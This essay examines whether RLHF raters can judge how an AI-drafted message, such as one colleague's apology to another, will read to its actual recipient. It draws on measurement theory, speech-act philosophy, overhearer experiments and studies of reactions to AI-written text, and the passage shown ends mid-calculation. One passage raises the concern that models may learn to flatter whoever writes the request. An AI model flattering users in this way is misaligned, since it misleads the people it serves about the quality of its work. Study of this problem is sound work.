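# Can raters judge how a message will read to the person who receives it?

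## The message, its recipient and the rater

People use AI systems such as ChatGPT to write messages to one another, and they often ask for a warm or professional tone. The systems learned what such messages look like partly from raters, people whom a developer pays to compare pieces of text. The raters will never receive the messages, and a message that seems warm to a rater may not seem warm to its recipient.

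The practice is common enough to matter. The examples in Associated Press' *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026) run from birthday tributes and love letters to breakup texts and wedding vows. At work it is more routine. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, writing is the most common work task, and in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, writing accounts for 28 to 42 percent of work conversations, depending on the country. (Writing is a broad category, and much of it never goes to any particular person, so these figures are a ceiling.)

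Take a small case. Priya missed a deadline, so her colleague Marcus had to give a presentation without her figures. She tells an AI system what happened and asks it for "a warm, professional apology". Suppose the system could write either of two drafts. Draft A is long, emotional and polished:

> Dear Marcus, I want to offer you my most sincere apologies for the missed deadline. I have thought about little else since, and I feel truly awful. You are one of the most generous and talented people I have the privilege of working with, and letting you down is the last thing I would ever want to do. Please know how deeply I value your patience and our partnership. I am committed to learning from this and to being the colleague you deserve. With heartfelt regret, Priya

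Draft B is short:

> Marcus, I'm sorry. I didn't get you the figures on time, and you had to stand up and present without them. That left you explaining gaps that were mine. The figures are finished and attached. If it would help, I'll send them to everyone who was in the room and tell them the delay was my fault. Priya

Draft A shows far more feeling but doesn't mention what Marcus went through. Draft B mentions his bad morning and includes an offer to repair some of the damage, though it shows hardly any feeling. A sensible reader could prefer either, and so could Marcus, depending on how well he knows Priya, how the presentation went and whether she has done this before. *PersonaMail* (2026), a paper on a tool for drafting e-mail, makes the same point more generally, arguing that a good e-mail has to fit the writer's intent, the relationship and the context, and that fluency alone isn't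 enough.

Priya is the *user*, who asks the system for the message and sends it to Marcus, the *recipient*. The *rater* is a third person, who worked earlier, while the system was in training. We can imagine a rater who sees Priya's request with drafts A and B side by side and has to pick one.

Rating such a message differs from rating an ordinary chat reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current edition dates from September 2026, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have to present tomorrow and are panicking. Two possible answers are a blunt one (practice, sleep, stop overthinking it) and a gentle one. The user is also the recipient, so the rater at least has the recipient's own words to go on. In Priya's case the rater has only Priya's words, because Marcus contributes nothing to the request and nobody asks him about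 the message afterwards.

Developers do collect some judgments directly from users. As Lambert describes in the book's chapter on preference data, chat applications sometimes show a user two answers and ask which one they prefer. This works well for a chat reply, because the user is also the reader. For the apology, the application would ask Priya, not Marcus. She knows Marcus better than any rater could, but she may also have her own reasons for liking a draft, such as how it makes her look. Lambert also mentions an open question, which he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a request should judge the answers, since models may learn to flatter whoever is asking. Neither answer to that question would give the recipient a say.

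### How preference training works

The method that carries a rater's choice into a model's writing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that they have already trained to follow instructions. From there, with Priya's request as the example, it goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives the request and writes two outputs, here drafts A and B.
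2. A rater reads the request and both drafts and chooses the better one. This is a *preference comparison*. The form may offer degrees, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly boil the answer down to a winner and a loser before training on it.
3. Developers collect a great many such choices, on all sorts of requests, and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*. It takes in a request and an output and returns a single number, and training pushes it to give the chosen output a higher number than the rejected one.
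4. The writing model then produces fresh outputs to a large set of requests. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the writing model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

No rater reads anything in step 4. If raters tended to pick drafts like A, the reward model will score effusive apologies highly, including apologies for things no rater considered, and the writing model will gradually produce more of them.

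RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and spend a growing share of their computing on this. But no program can check an apology. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives "Which tone is kinder?" as an example. Lambert also describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. So the tone of Priya's message depends heavily on the stage of training that uses people's choices.

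A choice also gives limited information about quality because, as Lambert points out, the winning output need only be better than the alternative on the screen. If both drafts would have annoyed Marcus, the rater still picks one, and the model still learns from that choice.

The rater in step 2 is now often an AI model. Lambert calls feedback from AI models a default method in the field. Price is a major reason, since a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more and an AI model's costs less than a cent. Humans remain in the process, and according to *Lecture 7* of the same course, the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Like a human rater, an AI grader is not Marcus, so the problem remains.

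### Reliability and validity

If a hundred raters compare the two drafts and ninety choose A, we know that most of them prefer A, but we don't yet know whether A is the better apology.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that people who collect judgments of this kind should treat them as measurements. They draw on 132 publications and on interviews with ten researchers who have run or worked on rating projects. A measurement's *reliability* is whether it can be repeated, that is, whether other raters, or the same raters next month, would make the same choice. Its *validity* is whether it captures what it is supposed to capture, which for Priya's apology is how Marcus will take it.

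A measurement can be very reliable and still wrong. Harvey and colleagues note that raters may agree because they all misunderstand a concept in the same way or share a flawed assumption about it. For example, if every rater takes length as a sign of sincerity, they will agree closely about draft A.

Teams still rely on agreement between raters, mainly because it is easy to compute. It requires only several raters on the same item, whereas checking validity requires some access to the truth. Most of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement does not guarantee correct answers, but many pursued it because reviewers expect it. Teams also tend to check reliability only in part, measuring whether raters agree with each other but not whether each rater gives the same answer twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers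 in the main archive of language-technology research reported asking the same raters to judge the same items again.

People can judge the quality of writing very reliably under good conditions. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays two at a time, choosing the stronger essay in each pair. The resulting order had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. But nobody wrote those essays to a particular person, and the shared view of experienced geography teachers is probably as close to the truth about a geography essay as anyone can get. An apology is addressed to someone who isn't one of the raters and who may see it differently from all of them.

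The same difficulty shows up in the assumptions behind RLHF. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three: that each rater has a preference between the two outputs, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the true signal when they disagree. The paper argues that these hold to varying degrees and that developers have no good tools for telling when. Even if all three hold, the result is an accurate record of what raters prefer. Using that record to judge which message Marcus would prefer requires a fourth assumption, that recipients prefer the same thing as raters.

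It also matters why a rater goes wrong, because the remedies differ. Harvey and colleagues separate five causes. A rater who ignores the instructions needs retraining, and vague instructions need rewriting. Two other causes fit Priya's case better. The material may not contain enough information to settle the answer, in which case a more careful rater won't help. Or the rater may not be the kind of person whose judgment the task calls for. A conscientious, well-trained stranger reading Priya's request could run into both problems.

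### What a comparison cancels

Not every difference between raters and recipients does damage, however. Some of them vanish in the comparison.

Imagine that readers privately score each draft out of ten before choosing. The scores here are made up.

| Reader | Draft A | Draft B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 6.0 | 7.0 | B |
| Generous rater, half a point higher on everything | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |
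| Rater who adds a point and a half for polish | 7.5 | 7.0 | A |

The generous rater scores both drafts half a point higher than the typical rater does, but makes the same choice. The third rater agrees with the typical rater on draft B's score, yet chooses a different draft from the other two raters.

Examiners worked this out long before chatbots existed. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, sets out the reasoning for judges who compare exam scripts from different examination boards. Some judges are severe and some are lenient, and when they award marks one at a time this is a real nuisance. Write a judge's impression of each script as a sum:

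> impression of A = quality of A − judge's severity + random error in judging A
>
> impression of B = quality of B − judge's severity + random error in judging B

The judge picks whichever script makes the stronger impression, so only the difference between the impressions matters. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the severity and leaves the difference in quality plus some noise. The noise can change a single choice, but it tends to average out over many. Reward models have the same property, since adding a constant to all their scores changes none of the predicted choices.

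This matters for the *rater-recipient gap*, the difference between how raters judge a message and how its recipients take it. If raters score every apology half a point higher than recipients do, the error is harmless for preference training, though it would matter if Priya wanted to know whether a draft was good enough to send at all. The same holds if Marcus is in such a bad mood that he would mark down any message from Priya by three points. An error can do harm when it affects one draft more than the other, for example if raters give A extra credit for eloquence that doesn't move Marcus, or miss how much B's offer to set the record straight would mean to him. Such an error can affect training even without changing which draft wins overall, because the reward model learns from how often each kind of draft wins.

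A rater's severity cancels out only if the same rater judges both drafts. Some teams collect scores for single outputs and pair them afterwards. If a lenient rater scored A and a severe one scored B, the comparison then includes the difference in their severity. The judges also have to share an idea of what "better" means, which Bramley treats as essential to the method's validity. Favoritism toward one kind of script does not cancel out, so the studies he reviews usually kept judges away from scripts from their own board.

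Bramley's method checks for judges with odd ideas by flagging anyone whose choices are surprising given everyone else's. This check doesn't suit Priya's apology, because the rater who disagrees with the others could be the one who reads the drafts as Marcus would. If all the raters are too easily swayed by polished writing, the check won't detect it, and the reward model will learn their bias in full.

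Drafts A and B differ in length, emotion, polish and the amount of detail about Marcus. Raters might give a draft credit for any of these when Marcus would not. When does their choice between A and B match his?

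## What makes a message warm, professional or apologetic

A rater can reliably make the same choice as Marcus only if they both judge the drafts by the same standard, and it isn't obvious what that standard should be. Anyone can count the words in draft A, but whether it is warm, professional or an apology depends on things outside the wording.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is sending a friend a secret signal. A camera would record the same movement twice. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the second boy's clumsy wink, and the joke fails if his friends think he is really winking. Ryle called "He rapidly closed his right eyelid" a *thin description*, and it fits all three boys. To give a *thick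 description*, which covers what each boy is doing, we have to know about the signal, the friend and the joke.

Geertz lists five marks of a wink. The boy does it deliberately, to someone in particular, to convey a particular message, according to a code that people around him share, and without the other people present knowing. Priya's apology has most of these marks too. She means it for Marcus, it concerns one bad morning, and it relies on a practice of apologizing that neither of them invented. The rater, like the other people present at the wink, is outside the exchange. The rater also doesn't strictly see an apology, because nobody has sent either draft yet. Reading a draft is closer to watching a rehearsal, which is another case in Ryle's story.

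A *socially constituted quality* is one that a text has only because of shared conventions and how people take it. Being an apology and being professional are both such qualities. Neither is a separate thing added to the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes his example of a statesman who signs a peace treaty. The statesman ends a war by writing the seven letters of his name, without performing a second action to end it. Priya likewise apologizes by sending Marcus a few sentences, but the same sentences in a textbook on business writing would not be an apology.

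### Apologizing and winning forgiveness

The distinction that matters most here comes from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, which separates three things a person can do with one utterance. Priya writes words that mean the figures were late and the fault was hers (a *locutionary* act). In writing them, she apologizes (an *illocutionary* act). By writing them, she may calm Marcus down, get him to forgive her, or annoy him further (*perlocutionary* acts).

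A rough way to tell apologizing from its effects is to ask whether someone can do the thing by saying that they are doing it. If Priya writes "I apologize" in the right circumstances, she has apologized, but she can't earn forgiveness by writing "I hereby earn your forgiveness". Austin's own example is that we can say "I warn you that" but not "I alarm you that".

Austin holds that a speaker hasn't warned an audience unless they hear the words and take them as a warning. He calls this *uptake*. By the same reasoning, Priya hasn't apologized unless Marcus recognizes her message as an apology. Marcus can recognize it and stay furious, because accepting the apology would be a separate act on his part.

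The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) set a stricter standard in *Grounding in Communication*. They argue that a speaker has asked a question only once the listener gives evidence of understanding it, for example by answering. In a recorded conversation they describe, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies, "have a car?" Alan has uttered a question, but on their account he hasn't yet asked her anything. By this standard, a rater sees at most the sender's half of an apology, without the recipient's evidence of understanding.

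Philosophers disagree about whether uptake is necessary. Some think the speaker's intention or the conventions settle the matter, whatever the listener makes of it. *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake* (2023) put the question to the public in two experiments, with 401 and 2,003 people. Participants read short stories in which a listener misunderstands what the speaker is doing. In one, a waitress says "No thank you" to a chef so conceited that he takes it for a polite yes. Nearly everyone agreed that she had refused. People also tended to agree that speakers in similar stories had warned or told someone something, and they agreed least about promises. The researchers didn't test apologies. An apology is arguably closer to a promise than to a refusal, since it too should change how things stand between two people, so agreement about apologies might also be near the lower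 end. The researchers also caution that the phrasing of the question may have nudged people toward "yes".

Austin makes a passing remark that matters more for raters than this dispute. He writes that a judge who hears an utterance should be able to decide which illocutionary act the speaker performed, but not which effects it achieved. This conflicts slightly with his own view of uptake, because hearing Priya's words doesn't tell a judge whether Marcus understood them. The sensible reading is that a judge can tell what a competent listener would take the words to be. A rater can then say that draft B is an apology, unless Marcus misunderstands it, but can't say whether he will forgive her.

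### How the three qualities differ

"Warm, professional apology" sounds like a single order. It combines three qualities that depend on the recipient to different degrees.

An apology needs certain content. John Searle, a student of Austin's, set out conditions for various acts of this kind in *Speech Acts* (1969). His table has an entry for thanking but none for apologizing, though it takes only small changes to get one from the other:

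1. The message refers to something the speaker did or failed to do.
2. That act was bad for the hearer, and the speaker believes so.
3. The speaker regrets it.
4. The message counts as an expression of that regret.

Readers can't check the third condition from the page because it concerns Priya's mind. An apology is still an apology even if it is insincere, though it is a defective one.

In *Reconciliation*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2021) sets a higher standard for a genuine apology: recognition that one did wrong, remorse and sympathy, a willingness to act differently, and humility. Regret about how things turned out isn't enough. He cites the editor of the Danish newspaper that printed satirical cartoons of Muhammad. The editor apologized for the hurt feelings of Muslims but not for publishing the cartoons, and many Muslims did not accept the apology. Priya would make the same mistake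 on a smaller scale if she wrote "I'm sorry if the late figures caused any inconvenience", and a rater could notice it without knowing anything about Marcus.

Drafts A and B both avoid that mistake. Both name the missed deadline and accept the blame, so judging by the text alone, both are apologies. They differ in Bovens's further components. Draft B offers amends, including a public admission of fault, which Bovens treats as a way of restoring respect to the victim, but it doesn't promise to do better. Draft A makes that promise and shows plenty of humility, perhaps too much for a late spreadsheet, but it offers no amends. Which omission is worse depends partly on the victim, as *When apologies work* (Fehr and Gelfand, 2010) found among students who imagined an offense.

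"Professional" depends on the norms of a group. A line like "I feel truly awful" might pass without comment in one office and cause some embarrassment in another, and neither office is wrong about English. Part of what the norms regulate is politeness, and for that there is a well-known formula. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), start from the idea that many ordinary acts threaten someone's self-image or freedom of action. A request does this to the person who has to deal with it. The weight of such an act is a sum:

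> weight = social distance between speaker and hearer + hearer's power over speaker + ranking of the imposition in their culture

The heavier the act, the more effort the speaker should put into softening it. Suppose that Priya's message also asks Marcus to call everyone back for twenty minutes so that they can see the correct figures. With made-up scores from 1 to 5, it works out like this:

| Who Marcus is | Distance | Power | Imposition | Weight |
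|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peer on Priya's team | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Priya's manager | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| A peer at another company whom she has never met | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

If Marcus is a peer, "Could you get everyone back for twenty minutes?" is fine. If he is a manager, Priya would do better with something like "I know your week is full, but would it be possible to bring everyone back briefly?" A close colleague who received the second version might wonder why she was being so formal. Adding the inputs is a crude model, and they aren't fully separate. For example, calling meetings may be a routine part of a manager's job, in which case the imposition deserves a 2 and the total falls to 8. Still, the formula shows how a correct judgment of the same sentence can change when only the relationship changes.

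Of the three qualities, warmth depends most on the reader. Raters can spot its conventional signs, such as first names, thanks and some attention to the other person's feelings. But people also say things like "it was a very warm letter and it left me cold", where the first half describes the manner and the second half the effect. Priya presumably wants the effect. In Austin's terms, that makes warmth largely perlocutionary, and she has no formula for performing it. In this respect, "warm" is more like "funny" than "apologetic". Anyone can study techniques for being funny, but if the audience doesn't laugh, it's hard to insist that the joke worked.

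### Three standards of success

So what would it mean for Priya's message to succeed? There are at least three candidate standards:

- The *convention standard*: competent readers who share the relevant conventions would call the message warm, professional or an apology.
- The *actual-recipient standard*: Marcus takes it that way.
- The *reasonable-recipient standard*: a reasonable person in Marcus's position would take it that way.

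In easy cases all three give the same answer. Three harder cases separate them.

| Case | Convention | Actual recipient | Reasonable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full apology that Marcus refuses | Succeeds | Succeeds as an apology, doesn't win forgiveness | Succeeds as an apology |
| A curt note that Marcus finds warm | Fails | Succeeds | Depends on how much history this person knows |
| A form letter that strangers admire | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, if this person has seen it before |

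When Priya sends draft B with a promise to do better, Marcus replies that he doesn't accept it. It would be odd to conclude that she didn't apologize, because then he would have had nothing to refuse. Bovens's account of humility explains why a refused apology is still an apology. By apologizing, Priya gives Marcus the authority to accept or refuse, and he uses that authority when he says no. If forgiveness were the test, a manipulative message that won forgiveness would also count as a better apology than an honest one that didn't. The actual-recipient standard is therefore plausible for apologies only if the relevant reaction is uptake.

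Priya's note to Marcus reads, in full, "Figures attached. I'm an idiot. Lunch is on me." Most strangers would call it brusque, but Marcus finds it warm. The two have worked together for nine years and always write to each other like this, and anything longer would alarm him. It seems perverse to tell him he is mistaken. Under the reasonable-recipient standard, the note counts as warm only if the reasonable person shares those nine years, and such a person is hard to distinguish from Marcus.

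For the form letter, suppose that Priya sent Marcus the text of draft A in March, after a different missed deadline, and now sends it again unchanged, since nothing in it is specific to this occasion. Readers who see it once may find it moving, but Marcus has seen it twice. One of Geertz's marks of a wink is that it is addressed to someone in particular, and the letter is addressed to Marcus only by the name at the top.

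None of the three standards suits all three qualities. For "apology", the convention standard does most of the work, with uptake as a further requirement if Austin is right. For "professional", the reasonable recipient seems about right, as long as this person belongs to the same workplace. If Marcus considers every e-mail that uses his first name unprofessional, in an office where everyone uses first names, he is the one who has the norm wrong. For "warm", Marcus has very nearly the last word. (Nearly, because he may have skimmed the message and missed half of it.)

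The reasonable-recipient standard also has a limit. Bovens discusses the legal "eggshell skull" rule, under which an offender is liable for all the harm from a minor injury, even if an ordinary victim would have suffered much less. Similarly, if Marcus is unusually anxious about his standing at work, a message that would satisfy a reasonable colleague may leave him miserable. Priya knows this about him, so she can't defend the message just by saying that a reasonable colleague would have been satisfied.

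### The argument from public conventions

The best argument for letting strangers judge such messages is short:

1. Public conventions make a message warm, professional or apologetic.
2. Raters know these conventions.
3. Anyone who knows the conventions can tell whether a message meets them.

So raters can judge whether a message is warm, professional or apologetic.

Geertz gives the best support for the opening premise when he writes, "Culture is public because meaning is." He means that what counts as a wink isn't private to anyone's mind. Likewise, Marcus can't decide on his own what an apology is. If he took an automatic out-of-office reply for one, he would be wrong, and any rater could see that.

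However, this premise fits apologies much better than warmth, which is mostly an effect on the reader. A defender of raters can fairly reply that effects depend on conventions too, so someone who knows the conventions will also know what usually warms people. Austin himself remarks that words, unlike a push or a shove, influence people through the conventions of language. Knowing what usually works is very useful for a system that writes messages for millions of people, but it is knowledge about recipients in general, and the nine-year friendship shows how much one recipient can differ from the general case.

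Raters don't need to be able to state the conventions to know them. Ryle pointed out that people could reason correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning, and a rater may likewise recognize a bad apology without being able to say which condition it breaks. The more serious objection is that conventions differ between groups. Geertz tells of a Jewish trader named Cohen in the Moroccan highlands in 1912. After robbers attacked his shop, he and his local allies seized the robbers' flocks, and the robbers' tribe agreed to pay him five hundred sheep in damages. To the two Berber groups this was a proper settlement. The French officers in the nearby fort, applying their own conventions, decided that he was a spy for the rebels, put him in prison and took the sheep.

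People from different groups rate the politeness of the same office e-mail differently. A developer can account for this by hiring raters from the recipient's group if that group is large and easy to identify, such as American office workers or British nurses. This doesn't work for the norms of a six-person team, because the developer would have to hire the team itself.

The third premise is the weakest. Knowing the conventions isn't enough to apply them, because applying many of them requires facts about the situation. Brown and Levinson's formula illustrates this. A rater may know how to address a manager and a peer, but not know which one Marcus is. Austin makes the point more generally, describing the force of an utterance as a matter of conventions applied to the special circumstances of the occasion.

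Priya can supply some of the missing context by writing "Marcus is my manager" in her request, which lets the rater estimate the power term about as well as anyone. She could add that the presentation was to the board and that this is her second missed deadline. But she won't write down nine years of shared jokes, and she may not know all the ways they affect how Marcus reads her messages.

Under the convention standard, a rater can judge the message competently if they share the relevant norms and the request states the facts those norms depend on. Under the reasonable-recipient standard, the rater's competence depends on how much of Marcus's situation the request describes. Under the actual-recipient standard, the rater can only predict what Marcus will think, not judge the message.

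A preference comparison often requires raters to answer questions they aren't competent to answer. If one draft were a real apology and the other only expressed regret for "any inconvenience", raters could use the conventions of apology to choose between them. But drafts A and B are both apologies, so raters must choose on other grounds, such as personal taste or a guess about Marcus.

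## What raters do not know about the message they read

A rater who compares drafts A and B has never met Marcus and wasn't in the office when the figures failed to arrive. The rater also knows that an AI model wrote both drafts, whereas Marcus will probably assume that Priya wrote whichever one he gets.

### What Priya and Marcus share

Two people's *common ground* is what they know they share. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, divide it into two parts. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same groups, so two strangers who find out they both work at the University of Illinois can talk about "the stadium" without explaining which one. Personal common ground comes from what two people have talked about or seen together. In both cases, each person must know that the other knows. If Marcus has heard from a colleague that Priya's laptop died, but Priya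 doesn't know he has heard, she can't simply mention "the laptop business".

A rater from a similar office may have most of the communal part. The personal part is harder to get, and experiments with abstract shapes show how quickly it builds up. Clark and Bangerter describe a task from the 1960s in which people had to describe the same few odd drawings to a partner repeatedly. One drawing began as "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and ended as "the martini". With a partner who responded, the average description fell from ten words to two. When people spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener, their descriptions didn't get shorter. In a later version of the task, one pair never agreed on what a figure looked like, so the speaker called it "your monk and my machine gun" from then on.

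In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether a stranger who listens to a whole conversation understands it as well as the person being addressed. One person described twelve abstract figures so that a second person, the matcher, could put a copy of the set in the same order. They repeated the task several times with the same figures. Overhearers listened and tried to arrange the figures too. They did worse than the matchers, even when they had listened from the start and heard all the same words. Overhearers who began listening in the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start.

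One possible explanation is that the conversation went too fast for the overhearers. The director moves on as soon as the matcher has found the figure, whether or not an overhearer has. But Schober and Clark also let some overhearers stop and start the tape as they liked, and this didn't seem to help, according to *Interaction in dialogue*, Catchpole's (2006) doctoral thesis on overhearing. Schober and Clark preferred the explanation that a director and a matcher settle on the first description that happens to suit them both. The matcher can keep asking "which one?" until the description works, but an overhearer has to use whatever description worked for the matcher.

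Speakers seem to know this. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had speakers change partners midway through the task. Catchpole recounts that speakers went back to longer descriptions when the new partner had only listened in on the earlier rounds, but kept using the short ones when the new partner had been a member of the conversation, though not the person addressed.

This suggests that a rater of Priya's apology who had read every e-mail between her and Marcus would still not be quite in his position, because she has been able to adjust how she writes to him over nine years of his replies. Real raters usually see none of this history. They don't see Marcus's reply to the apology either, which is a further handicap. Catchpole cites an experiment in which overhearers picked out figures more accurately from a two-way conversation than from one person's uninterrupted description.

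A transcript may not show even communal common ground. Catchpole retells an unpublished experiment from 1968 in which a man stopped pedestrians in Boston to ask the way to a department store. When he spoke with a Missouri accent, they gave him longer directions than when he sounded local, although he hadn't told them he was from out of town. Someone who read only a transcript might well find those directions fussy, because it would leave out the accent that led pedestrians to give them.

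### How well outsiders do anyway

Outsiders can still understand a good deal. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues took transcripts from games like Schober and Clark's and showed them, out of context and in random order, to 60 people who had not taken part in the games. For each transcript, the reader had to pick the right figure out of twelve. Readers were right 62 percent of the time, compared with the 8.3 percent expected from guessing, though they did less well than the original players.

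To make the task harder, the researchers then chose ten games in which the players had developed especially private names. Each of 196 new readers saw one game, either in its original order or shuffled. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further factor of about four. Boyce and colleagues warn that the second effect may partly reflect a difference in effort between players and readers. Still, Schober and Clark's account would predict an advantage for the players, because they had helped to make the names and the readers had only read them.

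Outsiders found a description much easier to understand when it resembled the ones other groups had come up with. So a rater should be fairly good at reading a conventional apology from one colleague to another, and much worse at reading an unusual one, such as "I'm an idiot. Lunch is on me."

I would be careful about applying the 62 percent to tone, though, if only because the shapes task is easier for outsiders than rating is. The task has a correct shape, and the experimenters told readers after each choice whether they had found it, whereas a rater who misreads the warmth of a draft never finds out.

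Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, apply this research to conversational AI systems. They argue that the usual way of building these systems relies on overhearers in place of participants at four points: people continue conversations that someone else began, annotators label exchanges they took no part in, models learn from the resulting records, and outside judges evaluate the models. They argue that a system trained on such data has learned how overhearers see a conversation.

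Their own evidence is a small pilot on a different matter, when to ask for clarification. It used a game in which one player describes a picture and the other rebuilds it from clip art. Three annotators read 90 moments from recorded games and decided whether they would have asked a question. One would have asked 36 percent of the time and another 85 percent. Their agreement was 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers counted the original player as a fourth annotator, alpha fell to 0.02. The outsiders therefore agreed slightly more with each other than with the player, but both numbers are so low that the pilot mainly shows how unpredictable the decision is. The argument about data is stronger than the pilot because it rests on how developers collect the data, and it would hold even if the annotators had agreed perfectly.

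### Reading the writer's feelings

The best direct test of whether outsiders can tell what a text meant to someone involved used social media posts. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people in the United States to submit posts they had written in the past year and to mark which emotions each post expressed. They could choose several from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". This produced 729 posts labeled by the people who wrote them.

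Six other people then labeled each post using the same list. Three of them matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five AI models, all from the now-old generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labeled the posts. The researchers compared each group's majority labels with the author's.

They scored the match with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines *precision*, the share of the chosen labels that the author had also chosen, with *recall*, the share of the author's labels that the annotators found. These are the averages over all 28 labels:

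| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who differed from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| People who matched the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| AI models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The human annotators missed more than two thirds of the emotions that the authors reported. The models found about half, but they led only in recall, since their labels were no more likely to be right than those chosen by people who resembled the author.

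These scores are low partly because the test is strict. The list separates joy from excitement, so someone who picks one when the author picked the other gets no credit. The labels authors gave their own posts also contain some errors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can check what a person felt. But some failures occurred because the posts gave few clues to the feeling. One author introduced a new pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Very little in those words suggests optimism. Outsiders did nearly perfectly on posts that named the feeling or said "thank you", and poorly on many Reddit posts shown without the surrounding discussion.

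Demographic similarity produced a real but small gain of 0.04 in F1. Telling the AI models the author's age, gender and race made even less practical difference. These results fit the division between communal and personal common ground. People of the same age, gender and race as the author may share some habits of expression, but they haven't shared the author's personal experiences.

The study had no recipients, so it can't show how far raters differ from them. It compared outsiders with writers, and Marcus didn't write Priya's message, so he might misread her too. To measure that gap in the same way, the researchers would have needed to ask each writer's friends how they took the post, and then check whether strangers gave the same answers.

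### Why the sender can't simply tell us

Outsiders miss a lot, but Priya can also misjudge how her own message will sound, even if she has no wish to look good. In *Egocentrism over E-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues had people send a partner statements that were meant either sarcastically or seriously, some by e-mail and some by voice. The senders expected their partners to identify the tone nearly four times out of five in both cases. The partners came close to that by voice, but by e-mail they were right little more than half the time, barely better than guessing.

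The researchers attribute this to egocentrism. The sender knows what tone she intends and has trouble setting that knowledge aside, so the sarcasm seems to her to be in the words. Priya is sorry, so she may read an apologetic tone into draft B that Marcus, who has only the words, may not hear.

A stranger has an advantage here because, like Marcus, a rater can't hear Priya's voice in the draft. But the standard rating task removes some of this advantage by first showing the rater Priya's request, which asks for "a warm, professional apology". After reading that the message is supposed to be warm, the rater may find it easier to see warmth in it, whereas Marcus never sees the request. A developer could test for this by hiding the request from some raters and asking them only how the message comes across.

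### Who Marcus thinks wrote it

Even a rater who knew everything about Priya and Marcus would judge draft A as a model's output, while Marcus would read it as a letter from Priya.

This changes what the sentences are evidence of. If Priya wrote "I have thought about little else since," she was reporting on her week, and if Marcus believes her, he learns that the missed deadline bothered her. He can also tell from the letter's length that she spent part of an evening on it, despite being busy. If she instead typed a one-line prompt and pasted in the result, the same sentence may be false, and she didn't spend that time on the letter.

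*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, 2023) found that people judged an apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive when they knew the sender had used an AI tool for it. Marcus can't tell from the page whether Priya is sincere, and knowing how the message was produced gives him a new reason to doubt her sincerity.

In a survey that Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman reported in 2025, about 1,100 professionals judged a supervisor's congratulatory message after learning how much AI had contributed to it. Heavy use of AI lowered their view of the supervisor's sincerity more than their view of the supervisor's professionalism. When the supervisor had used only a little help, 83 percent considered the supervisor sincere, compared with between 40 and 52 percent when the supervisor had relied heavily on AI. For professionalism, the share fell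 from 95 percent to around 70. No supervisor had actually sent the respondents the message, so they were closer to raters than to Marcus, but they did know where the words came from.

A 2024 experiment comes closer to real recipients. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation they were in, then gave them a reply written by either a person or an AI system. Separately, the researchers varied who they said had written it. The AI replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

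Both halves of that result are true of the same texts, and this is why it makes little sense to ask how good an AI-written message is without saying what the recipient believes about it. If Priya keeps quiet about the AI system and Marcus suspects nothing, he credits her with the words, and a more eloquent draft probably helps her. If she tells him, or he guesses, he can credit her only with having asked for an apology and approved one. That isn't nothing. She still decided to apologize, and she could have decided not to. But the eloquence is no longer hers. (Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients face a version of the same choice.)

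Marcus's discovery could change which draft is better if it lowered one more than the other. An equal loss would cancel out, as a judge's severity does. The losses are probably unequal, because Draft A consists almost entirely of feelings, which mean little secondhand, while Draft B consists largely of facts and an offer. The figures are attached, and Priya will have to write to everyone who was in the room, no matter who worded her offer to do so.

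Made-up scores out of ten show how this could work. Say that Marcus would give draft A an 8 if he thought Priya wrote it and a 4 if he thought a model did, and that he would give draft B a 7 or a 6. If *p* is the probability that he suspects a model, the expected scores are:

> draft A: 8 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p* = 8 − 4*p*
>
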